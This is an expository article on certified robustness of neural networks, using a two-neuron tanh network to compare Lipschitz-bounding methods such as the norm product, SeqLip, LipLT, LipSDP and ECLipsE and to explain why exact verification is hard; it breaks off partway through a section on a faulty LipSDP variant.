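# Sound versus tight certificates: how a valid robustness bound can be loose, and what the looseness costs

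## What a certificate claims, and how soundness differs from tightness

A robustness certificate is a computed bound on how badly a machine-learning model can behave when its inputs change. In the early 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could alter an image classifier's answer. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks defeated a good number of them (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Testing against known attacks gives no guarantee about unknown ones, so a certificate relies instead on a proof that covers every change of a stated kind.

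A certificate is sound if the true worst case never exceeds its bound, and tight if the bound is close to that worst case. A sound bound can easily be too loose to use. We can see how this happens in a network small enough to check by hand.

### A network with two neurons

The function

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

is a neural network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant, and applies a fixed curve called the activation. Here the activation is tanh, which rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The output adds up the results with weights of its own. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, built this network to refute a published bounding method. It imitates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, with an error of at most 0.0843. It becomes a classifier if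 one reads off the sign: "positive" where f is above zero, "negative" where it is below.

At x = 0 the score is 2 tanh 1 − 0.5 = 1.023. An identity for hyperbolic functions turns the formula into

f(x) = 2 sinh 2 / (cosh 2x + cosh 2) − 0.5,

so the score falls steadily as x moves away from 0 in either direction. It reaches zero where cosh 2x = 4 sinh 2 − cosh 2, which happens at x = ±1.533. The nearest input with a different class is therefore 1.533 away.

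The slope at x is 1/cosh²(x + 1) − 1/cosh²(x − 1). Its size is largest near x = ±1.061, where it reaches 0.9335. (Pauli and colleagues needed only a rough value and put it at about 1, the steepest slope of the cosine.) A bound must be rounded up, to 0.934, because 0.93 is smaller than the true maximum.

### Robustness, margin and Lipschitz constant

Certifying a model against "small changes" requires defining what counts as small. The usual choice is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within some distance ε of a given input x. For a single-number input, this is the interval from x − ε to x + ε. For images, distance might mean the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the largest change to any one pixel. A classifier is robust at x for radius ε if it gives the same class to every input in the ball. The two-neuron network is robust at 0 for every radius below 1.533 and for none above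 it.

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score, and the prediction doesn't change as long as the margin stays positive. Here there are only two classes and f is the difference between their scores, so the margin is the absolute value of f, which is 1.023 at x = 0.

How fast can the margin shrink? The Lipschitz constant L answers this for a whole function at once. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

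L = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖, over all x ≠ x′.

For a smooth function of one variable, L is the steepest slope, which is 0.934 here. For a network with millions of weights, we can't read L directly from a formula, so we compute a Lipschitz bound L̂ instead. The bound is sound if L̂ ≥ L. The looseness factor κ = L̂ / L measures how much the bound exceeds L, and κ = 1 means the bound is exact.

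### Sound, complete, tight, vacuous

A certificate can be a distance or a score. For Brau and colleagues, it is a nonzero radius, returned by a program, within which the classifier is robust. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) use a score in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*. V is the largest amount by which any allowed input violates the desired property, and C is the number the verifier computes. The verifier is sound if V ≤ C always holds. So if a sound verifier computes a C of zero or below, no allowed input violates the property.

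A large family of methods has a one-line proof of soundness. These methods use relaxation, which replaces the set of behaviours the network can really show with a larger set that is easier to search. The maximum over the larger set cannot be smaller than the maximum over the real one, so it is a valid upper bound C. This holds for any set that contains every real behaviour, however large, but the bound's tightness depends on how much else the set contains.

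A certificate is a sufficient condition for robustness. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) calls a certificate "exact" only if it is also necessary. Its example is the linear classifier, whose exact certificate is the distance from the input to the separating line or plane. A verifier is complete if it settles every case, either by proving the property or by producing an input that breaks it. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown".

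Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, because it never certifies anything and so can't certify anything false. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls such a certifier vacuous. A proof that a model's error rate is at most 1 is equally vacuous.

### Attack, truth and certificate in order

Robustness fails if the score can drop by 1.023 or more within the ball of radius 1 around x = 0.

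| How one arrives at the figure | Largest fall in the score |
|---|---|
| An attack that tries only x = ±0.5 | 0.156 |
| The true worst case, at x = ±1 | 0.559 |
| A certificate using L̂ = 0.934 | 0.934 |
| A certificate using L̂ = 2 | 2.000 |

An attack is a search for an input that breaks the property. Everything it finds is a real input with a real score, so it can never report more than the true worst case. A sound certificate can never report less. Hence, for any model and any ball,

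worst case found by an attack ≤ true worst case ≤ certified bound.

The value L̂ = 2 comes from adding the two neurons' steepest slopes, each 1, as if both neurons could push the output the same way at the same input. They cannot, which is why κ is about 2.1. Even with the exact Lipschitz constant L, the certificate is loose, giving 0.934 when the true value is 0.559. This is because L is the steepest slope anywhere, and the certificate uses it throughout the ball. The score is nearly flat around x = 0 and steepest near x = 1.061, which is outside the ball.

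The order is reversed for distances, where the certified radius is at most the true distance to the nearest class change, which is at most the distance to any adversarial example that an attack finds. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, writes that attacks give an upper bound on the size of the perturbation needed to fool a model, but security requires a lower bound.

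For real networks the true robustness radius is usually unknown, so researchers report the certified radius, which bounds it from below, and the radius of a failure found by search, which bounds it from above. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares the two on a task with rotated images of handwritten digits, using optimisation as the search. The optimised radii are 3.4 times the certified radii on average, and the ratio for most samples is between 2 and 5. The 3.4 figure is an upper bound on the certificate's average looseness, since the search may have missed closer failures. The paper also uses this comparison to check soundness, counting a ratio of at least 1 as a pass. A ratio below 1 would refute a certificate, but a pass shows only that this search did not refute it.

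### Why the two errors differ

If the score starts at 1.023 and falls by at most L̂ per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero before the input has moved 1.023 / L̂. This guarantees a radius of 1.095 with L̂ = 0.934 and 0.51 with L̂ = 2. Both guarantees are true because the class changes only at a distance of 1.533. The overestimate only makes the guaranteed radius smaller.

If someone underestimates L and uses L̂ = 0.5, the formula returns a radius of 2.046. The guarantee is then false, because the ball of that radius contains x = 1.6, where the score is −0.048.

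A milder underestimate is in some ways worse because it is harder to detect. L̂ = 0.8 gives a radius of 1.279 at x = 0, which happens to be true, so a spot check there would find nothing wrong. At x = 1, where the score is 0.464, the same L̂ gives a radius of 0.580, but the class changes after a distance of 0.533. An unsound bound can produce true radii at many inputs and a false one at another, and the radius alone doesn't show whether it is true.

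Goodfellow argues that CLEVER's score is not a valid bound, because it is only an estimate of one. CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant near an input from gradients (slopes) at randomly sampled points. Goodfellow puts a very fine staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network, which rounds each input to the nearest step. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, including at the sampled points, so CLEVER scores the network as highly robust even though the staircase makes it almost no harder to fool. A true staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow also gives a version with steep, narrow ramps, which random samples nearly always miss.

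A network can therefore be robust even where it isn't certified. With L̂ = 2, a certifier must return "unknown" for the ball of radius 1 around x = 0, because the bound allows a fall of 2, which would exceed the margin of 1.023. The network is still comfortably robust there. Brau and colleagues go further and treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool without there being any way to prove it, while a linear classifier with small margins is trivial to certify but easy to fool.

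The opposite mistake, concluding that a model is robust because an attack failed, is at least as common. Gokavarapu and colleagues call this inference invalid because it treats the failure of one search as a statement about all inputs. An attack is conclusive only when it succeeds, which shows that the model is not robust.

### What soundness still depends on

Gokavarapu and colleagues write of their verification method, "Soundness is the only unconditional guarantee," meaning that V ≤ C holds however large the gap between V and C is. Their later results require a sound Lipschitz bound but don't assume it is tight, so a bound with κ = 1,000 meets this requirement as well as one with κ = 1.01.

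A certificate depends on assumptions, which the same paper lists at the start and calls "the price of certifiability". The first concerns which changes to the input are allowed. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of how the field presents its guarantees, that a certificate for a ball of small pixel changes is unlikely to cover an image that has been rotated or shifted sideways. Covering a change in the whole population of inputs requires a further assumption.

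The certificate also covers only one model with fixed weights. If a memory fault can alter the weights, verification becomes much harder. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies verification when each weight may vary within a small interval. Even for networks with no nonlinear activation, where the usual verification problems are easy, this version is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

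Proofs of soundness normally assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) therefore distinguishes the ideal radius, which is proven sound, from the radius a program returns, which may not be sound. Murray found false certificates from a formally verified certifier that assumes the network runs in real arithmetic. The looseness of the Lipschitz bound did not prevent these false certificates, though for ordinarily trained models they appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice.

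### Stable is not the same as correct

Suppose the correct answer at x = 0 is "negative" but the two-neuron network answers "positive". The certified radius is still 1.095, because the calculation does not use the true label. The certificate guarantees only that the answer does not change within that radius. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified ball. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, therefore counts only test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the certificate covers at the chosen radius.

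Cullen and colleagues base a broader criticism on this. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest class-changing example, though papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already tampered with the input, the nearest class-changing example may be the unaltered original. Their extreme case is a classifier that returns the same class with a score of 0.75 for every input, so every input gets a certificate but none of the certificates is informative. They conclude that today's guarantees may offer more "security theater" than security.

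That complaint seems too strong when the attacker's budget is known. If a deployed input has a certificate of radius ε and the attacker could have moved it by at most ε, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this. The prediction on the original may still have been wrong, which no robustness certificate can rule out. The complaint does hold when nobody can justify a figure for the budget.

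### Why exact answers are out of reach

For the two-neuron network, calculus gives the true distance, so no certificate is needed. This doesn't work for larger networks, and the reason is easiest to see in networks that use the ReLU activation, max(0, z). A ReLU either passes its input through (active) or outputs zero (inactive). Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network is linear, and linear programming finds the worst case quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity.

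There is almost certainly no way to avoid checking them all in general. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nobody knows an algorithm for them that avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

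The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three statements be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails, and it uses a single ReLU. Add up the outputs for all clauses and ask whether any input makes the total reach the number of clauses. A complete verifier that answered this question quickly would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

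*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had offered the violating input as the short proof without showing that it could be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active ReLUs, which takes one bit per neuron. The component meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also failed. They replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer.

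Strictly speaking, NP-completeness applies to finding a violating input. Certification requires a proof that no such input exists, a problem Wurm lists as co-NP-complete. This is a problem for certification because a failure has a short proof, the pattern that leads to it, while robustness, as far as anyone knows, need not have one.

Several apparent escapes turn out to be closed:

- Narrow networks do not help. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), the search for a violating input is NP-complete even with only four neurons per layer.
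- Nor does random noise on the weights, which might have been expected to break up contrived cases. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds Gaussian noise of size 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and shows that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every starting network.
- Computing L in place of the worst case is no easier. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that the exact constant is NP-hard to compute for ReLU networks of two layers.

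*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sound L̂ with κ below 10, or even below 1,000, for every such network.

These are statements about the worst case. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard, and complete verifiers do succeed on some useful ones. Katz and colleagues ran theirs on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours in total, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. Running time also depended heavily on the size of the ball. Around one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01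 and about four hours at radius 0.1. Tools have improved a good deal since 2017, but the choice that Gokavarapu and colleagues describe remains. One can either use only models that are easy to certify or accept an answer of "unknown" for some inputs.

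## Computing a Lipschitz bound, and where it becomes loose

Methods for computing a Lipschitz bound L̂ differ in how much of the network they use. The fastest uses only the size of each weight matrix. Better ones use the matrices themselves, and the slowest also use the biases, the constants that neurons add before applying the activation. Much of the looseness arises because a method that ignores the biases has to return a number that holds for all possible biases, so the worst ones determine the bound even if the network's own biases are far from them.

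### Multiplying the layer norms

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias. The bias shifts any two inputs equally, so it drops out of their difference. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. When one function feeds another, their Lipschitz constants at worst multiply. For a network with N weight matrices and activations of slope at most 1, this gives

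L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖.

Computing the Lipschitz bound requires one norm per layer, which programs usually approximate by power iteration. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so its result needs a separate check.

The activations also contribute factors to the bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give these as 1 for ReLU and tanh, ¼ for the sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU. Earlier work used 1 for the sigmoid, which is sound but makes the bound 4¹⁰ (about a million) times too large over ten sigmoid layers. Using 1 for GELU is an underestimate, and after ten layers the product could be too small by a factor of 3.4.

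Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input x to its output φ(x). The bound for such a block is 1 plus the constant of φ. Twenty blocks in sequence, each with a φ of constant 1, give a bound of 2²⁰, again about a million. The true constant may be far smaller, since φ(x) can partly cancel x. Luo and colleagues prove that, for any network without loops, multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding up the results gives a valid bound.

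In the two-neuron network, W₁ is the column (1, 1) and W₂ is the row (1, −1). Each has norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

### Why the product is loose

The bound is loose first because it ignores direction. W₁ turns every change in the input into a change along (1, 1), where both neurons move together. W₂ responds most strongly to changes along (1, −1), where the neurons move apart, and maps changes along (1, 1) to zero. Without the activations, this network would be constant and L would be 0. The product bound is still 2, because it is calculated as if each layer's most-stretched output always lay in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

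The second cause is that the activations cannot all reach their maximum slope at the same input. The slope of the two-neuron network is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of tanh at x + 1 and x − 1. The first reaches its maximum of 1 at x = −1 and the second at x = 1. In a deep network, most activations are below their maximum slope at any given input (an inactive ReLU has slope 0). Each of these weakens the signal passing through it, but the product bound is computed as if every activation had its maximum slope.

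This looseness multiplies across layers. If the bound on each of ten layers is loose by a factor of 1.5, the product is loose by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

That figure of 1.5 is realistic, at least for random weights. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, report a product bound of 5,187 for a random ReLU network with 20 layers of 40 neurons, while a tighter sound method gave 3.2. The true constant is at most 3.2, so the product is too large by a factor of at least 1,600, which works out at 1.45 per layer.

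### Correcting the direction at each junction

SeqLip, from the 2018 paper that proved computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, accounts for the misalignment between layers. For each pair of consecutive layers, it works out how much of the signal stretched by the first can reach the directions that the second stretches, given activation slopes between 0 and 1.

A simplified version needs only the leading directions. Let u be the direction in which a layer's most-stretched signal comes out, and v the direction that the next layer stretches most. Let r and r′ be the ratios of the second-largest to the largest singular value in the two matrices (the singular values are a matrix's stretching factors along perpendicular directions). As Luo and colleagues state the result, one may multiply the product bound at that junction by

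The expression is √((1 − r − r′) m + r + r′ + r r′), where m is the maximum of ⟨t·v, u⟩² over slopes t in [0, 1].

In the two-neuron network, each matrix has only one nonzero singular value, so r = r′ = 0. With u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2, the inner product is (t₁ − t₂)/2, which is at most ½, so the bound falls from 2 to 1.

The saving shrinks quickly when a matrix has several large singular values. At r = r′ = ½ the factor is √1.25, which loosens the bound. If one singular value dominates each layer and the leading directions are random and independent, the factor tends to 1/π in wide layers. Ten layers have nine junctions, so the bound would fall by a factor of π⁹, or about 30,000. Luo and colleagues caution that the directions in real networks are not independent.

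The full version of SeqLip keeps all the singular values, which makes it computationally demanding. It maximises a convex function over a cube of slopes, so the maximum lies at one of 2ⁿ corners for n neurons. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues warn in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the usual greedy search over corners can miss the maximum and return a number below L. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, SeqLip finished within ten minutes for layers of 10 neurons but not for layers of 20.

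Even where SeqLip finished, its bound was very loose. For a network with 20 layers of 10 neurons, the product bound was 12,360 and SeqLip gave 420, but the true constant was below 5. SeqLip still multiplies the worst cases of separate junctions, although the slopes that are worst at one junction may not produce the signal that is worst for the next.

### Splitting off the linear part

LipLT takes much less computation. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, start from the observation that the product bound would be the same if the activations could fall as steeply as they rise. Tanh never falls, so its slope is never negative. If its slope could be anywhere between −1 and 1, the two-neuron network could have s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, and the network's slope really would be 2.

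To use this fact, they write the activation as φ(z) = z/2 + ψ(z). If φ has slopes between 0 and 1, the remainder ψ has slopes between −½ and ½. The network is then a linear function plus a remainder, and for one hidden layer

L ≤ ½ ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

This bound can't exceed the product bound, because ‖W₂W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖. In the two-neuron network, W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, so the linear part vanishes and the bound is ½ · 2 = 1.

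With a single hidden layer, the formula improves on the product bound by at most a factor of 2, because its second term is always half that bound. The two-neuron network achieves the full factor of 2. If W₁ and W₂ are perfectly aligned, there is no improvement. Fazlyab and Entesari's team extend the method to deeper networks, where they find it significantly tighter than the product bound with a similar amount of computation in practice. They also say it is less accurate than LipSDP, the method from the 2019 paper.

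### One inequality for all the neurons

LipSDP handles direction and activation slopes together. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. The hidden neurons' inputs then differ by Δv = W₁Δx, their outputs by some Δa, and the network's output by W₂Δa. An activation with slopes between 0 and 1 never reverses a change or enlarges it, so Δaᵢ lies between 0 and Δvᵢ. Hence

Δaᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron i.

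Now choose a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron, called a multiplier, and look for a number ρ such that

‖W₂Δa‖² − ρ ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ Δaᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≤ 0 for all vectors Δx and Δa.

The sum is never negative for the real network, so the rest of the left side cannot be positive. Therefore ‖W₂Δa‖² ≤ ρ ‖Δx‖², and L̂ = √ρ is a sound bound. The condition is equivalent to a certain symmetric matrix having no positive eigenvalue. Finding the smallest such ρ is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves to a global optimum.

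For the two-neuron network, give both neurons the same multiplier λ. In the coordinates (Δx, Δa₁, Δa₂) the matrix has rows

(−ρ, λ, λ), (λ, 1 − 2λ, −1), (λ, −1, 1 − 2λ).

1. Along (0, 1, −1) the eigenvalue is 2 − 2λ, so λ must be at least 1.
2. On the remaining plane the matrix has rows (−ρ, √2 λ) and (√2 λ, −2λ), and it has no positive eigenvalue exactly when ρ ≥ λ.

The smallest ρ is therefore 1, and L̂ = 1. Anyone can check the answer without repeating the search, because the eigenvalues at λ = ρ = 1 are 0, 0 and −3.

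Unequal multipliers would not help. If Δx = 1 and Δa = (1, 0), one neuron is at full slope and the other is flat, so every term with a multiplier vanishes and the condition becomes 1 − ρ ≤ 0.

The remaining gap, between LipSDP's bound of 1 and the true Lipschitz constant of 0.934 at c = 1, arises because LipSDP ignores the biases. The steepest slope of tanh(x + c) − tanh(x − c) approaches 1 as c grows, so a bound that doesn't depend on c must be at least 1 to hold for every network in this family. At c = 1, the looseness factor κ is 1.07 for LipSDP and 2.14 for the product bound.

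LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer and takes less computation. Both use a diagonal matrix of multipliers. A third variant couples pairs of neurons, but its soundness proof is faulty.

In 2019 Fazlyab and colleagues used LipSDP-Neuron to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer, which took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 12 minutes for 3,000. For deep networks, they split the network into short pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. They could then bound a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes, but the multiplication brings back the product bound's looseness at every split.

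How tight is LipSDP on trained networks? On classifiers of handwritten digits with five hidden layers, the same paper reports that its bounds almost coincide with the true constant. But it measures the truth by multiplying all the weight matrices together and taking the norm of the result, which it treats as a lower bound on L. This is not a lower bound in general. Take

g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1).

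The first ReLU is active only for x > 0 and the second only for x < −1, so the slope is never more than 1. The weight matrices multiply to 2, so their product is not a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The reported closeness to such a product is therefore weaker evidence of tightness than it looks, though LipSDP-Neuron was still tighter than the other methods in the comparison. For a smooth network, the size of the gradient at any input would have been a safe lower bound.

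### Solving the inequality layer by layer

LipSDP's matrix includes every neuron in the network, so it grows with each added layer. Xu and Sivaranjani describe the computation time as exponential in depth, but their timings look closer to cubic. With 60 neurons per layer, going from 10 to 25 layers raised the time from 28 seconds to 417.

Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the large matrix has nonzero blocks only on and next to its diagonal. The ECLipsE family of algorithms uses this to pass through the network once. Let Λᵢ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer i. Starting from M₀ = I, compute

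Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ

for each hidden layer, and finish with L̂ = √‖W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ‖. Here too the activations have slopes between 0 and 1. Any multipliers that keep every Mᵢ positive definite (all its eigenvalues above zero) give a sound bound, so a poor choice costs only tightness.

LipSDP chooses all the multipliers together. ECLipsE chooses them one layer at a time by solving a small semidefinite program that accounts for later layers only through the next weight matrix. Its total computation grows linearly with depth, and the extra slack in its bound comes from never revising an earlier choice. ECLipsE-Fast avoids optimisation by using a formula for one multiplier per layer, λᵢ = 2 / ‖Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ‖, which doesn't depend on the next layer.

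The two-neuron network shows how much this shortcut loosens the bound. The formula gives λ = 1. Then M₁ has eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1), the only direction that W₂ uses, and the bound is √2. ECLipsE takes W₂ into account and raises λ towards 2, so the eigenvalue along (1, −1) also approaches 2 and the bound approaches 1.

The table compares these values with the results Xu and Sivaranjani obtained on a laptop for the random network with 20 layers of 40 neurons. The bounds are rounded up.

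| Method | Two-neuron network | Random network | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 2 | 5,187.45 | not reported |
| SeqLip | 1 | no result | over 600 |
| LipLT | 1 | not tested | not tested |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.415 | 50.76 | 0.03 |
| ECLipsE | 1 | 10.58 | 22.8 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 1 | 10.94 | 32.2 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 3.20 | 51.1 |
| True constant | 0.934 | unknown | |

ECLipsE-Fast seems to offer the best trade-off here between computing time and tightness. It takes a few hundredths of a second and gives a bound 99% smaller than the product bound. Whether LipSDP-Neuron is worth the extra computing time depends on the use, since it reduces L̂ by a further factor of 16 and so makes the certified radius 16 times larger.

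The differences widen with depth. For a random network with 70 layers of 60 neurons, the product bound was 7.4 × 10¹³. ECLipsE-Fast gave 2.8 million in 0.13 seconds, and ECLipsE gave 9,118 in under three minutes. LipSDP-Neuron, applied to the network in pieces of ten layers, gave 1,761. GLipSDP, a related program that had matched the uncut LipSDP-Neuron on all the smaller networks, gave 201 in about nine minutes. If GLipSDP also matches the uncut LipSDP-Neuron here, cutting the network loosened the bound by a factor of almost 9. For most of the wider networks, though, GLipSDP ran past the one-hour limit.

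These networks show how the methods compare and how slack grows with depth, but their weights are random, so they don't show how loose the bounds are on networks people use.

### Bounds that hold only in a region

All the numbers so far bound the global constant, which covers every pair of inputs. A certificate for one input needs only the local constant, which covers pairs inside a chosen region such as a ball around that input. The local constant is never larger than the global one, and restricting the region also makes the biases matter.

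When the two-neuron network's input x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the first neuron's input x + 1 is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second's is between −1.5 and −0.5. On both ranges the slope of tanh is between 0.180 and 0.787, so the network's slope s₁ − s₂ is at most 0.607 in absolute value. The true maximum is 0.606, reached at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so the bound is exact apart from rounding.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local does the same for deep networks. At each layer it

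1. bounds how far each neuron's input can move within the ball, using the matrix Mᵢ₋₁ from the layer before,
2. adds this range to the neuron's value at the centre of the ball,
3. finds the smallest and largest activation slope on that range, and
4. chooses the multipliers with these narrower slopes and moves on to the next layer.

A ReLU whose range doesn't include zero is then simply linear and adds no slack.

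Restricting the bound to a small enough ball can lower it by many orders of magnitude. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a random network of 30 layers with 128 neurons each, using leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where ReLU has none. The product bound was 3.1 × 10¹⁰. The most accurate version of their method gave 940,000 on a ball of radius 1, 85,000 at radius 1/5, and 0.0091 at radius 1/25. At radius 1/3125 it gave 0.00154, equal to the size of the gradient at the centre. The local constant can't be less than that, so the bound is exact there to the reported precision. The sharp drop between radius 1/5 and 1/25 is to be expected once the neurons' ranges no longer include the kink at zero.

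The version without optimisation does much worse here, still returning 600,000 on the smallest ball. It gets a closed formula by replacing the lower slope of each activation with zero, so it treats a neuron that is certainly active as one that might be off.

A local Lipschitz bound can't replace a global one because it only limits slopes on the interval where it was computed. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 the bound is 0.607, and dividing the margin of 1.023 by it gives a radius of about 1.69. That certificate would be false, because the class changes at 1.533. The bound certifies a radius of only 0.5, and a larger radius requires a new bound on a larger interval.

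For the same reason, some comparisons in the ECLipsE-Gen-Local paper need care. For one 60-layer network, the paper's local bound is almost four billion times smaller than LipSDP's global bound. This mostly shows that a random network can be nearly flat in one place and steep in another, so it isn't evidence that LipSDP's bound on the global constant is loose.

The local method can also give a looser bound than a global method. On a network with 60 layers of 60 neurons, it returned 55.2 for a ball of radius 1, while GLipSDP's global bound was 3.5. A global bound holds in every ball, so 3.5 was also a valid local bound. It makes sense to run several sound methods and keep the smallest bound.

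Xu and Sivaranjani also give one certified-radius result, for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on steep slopes. The product bound was 236.5. At 20 sampled inputs, local bounds gave a mean certified radius 6.14 times larger than the product bound did. The gain is far smaller than on the deep random networks, which isn't surprising for a network with only four weight matrices.

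### Computing the constant exactly

A ReLU network with one hidden layer has slope W₂ diag(a) W₁, where aᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if not. LipMIP, which Luo and colleagues describe, maximises the size of this slope over the inputs x in a bounded region and the patterns a that can occur there. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. LipMIP works for distances measured by the largest change to any one coordinate or by the sum of the changes, which linear constraints can express, but it doesn't compute the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance.

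For the function g from earlier, the extra work gives a tighter bound. A method that ignores the biases must allow both ReLUs to be active at once, as they would be for some other bias, so it cannot return less than 2. The mixed-integer program includes the constraints x > 0 and x < −1. No input satisfies both, so the program returns 1.

The answer is exact except for specially arranged weights. If the bias in g were 0 instead of −1, the function would be x, with slope 1. Both ReLUs would then switch at x = 0, and a program allowed to count both as active there would return 2. That bound is still sound, and a tiny change to the biases makes the ReLUs switch at different points.

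The computation needs one yes-or-no variable for every neuron that can switch within the region, and its worst-case running time is still exponential. A small region helps because most neurons cannot switch within it and so need no variable.

### Attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain a component for which no global bound exists. Their input is a sequence of vectors called tokens. Dot-product attention replaces each token with a weighted average over the whole sequence:

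Attention(x) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Here Q, K and V are linear functions of the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each vector in K. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only ½, but this doesn't bound self-attention by itself, because the tokens affect both the scores that set the weights and the values that get averaged. Luo and colleagues argue that self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant because the known upper bounds grow with the size of the input. An example can prove this, but growing upper bounds can't, since the true slope might stay small beneath them.

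Take two tokens that are single numbers, 0 and t, and set all weights to 1. The first token's scores are both 0, so it gives weight ½ to each token and its output is t/2. Now move the first token slightly, by h. Its score for the second token becomes ht, which shifts about ht/4 of the weight onto that token. The second token has value t, so the output rises by about ht²/4. The first token's own value adds h/2. The slope is therefore

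½ + t²/4,

which has no limit as t grows. At t = 100 the slope is about 2,500. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 raises its output from 50 to about 99.

A finite bound must assume a limit on the size of the tokens. Luo and colleagues list several such bounds. For n tokens and inputs within distance R of zero, one grows like n² R² and a newer one like √n R². With the two tokens above and R = 10, they give 1,200 and about 520. The slope at tokens 0 and 10 is 25.5, so neither bound is loose by more than a factor of about 50, which is tolerable for a single layer. But a transformer stacks many attention layers, and their bounds multiply. Twelve layers with a bound of 520 each would give about 4 × 10³², even if the tokens stayed within the same limit throughout.

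## Checking the mathematics: when a tighter number is not a bound

A smaller L̂ gives a larger certified radius, but ranking methods by how small their L̂ is makes sense only if L̂ provably never falls below L. The most accurate published version of LipSDP does not meet this condition. Pauli and colleagues showed that it accepts a Lipschitz bound of 0 for the two-neuron network, whose slope reaches 0.934.

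### How coupling two neurons gives zero

Diagonal LipSDP adds one term per neuron to its inequality, 2λᵢ Δaᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δaᵢ), which is never negative for a real network. LipSDP-Network, the variant that Fazlyab and colleagues present as the most accurate, also adds a term for each pair of neurons:

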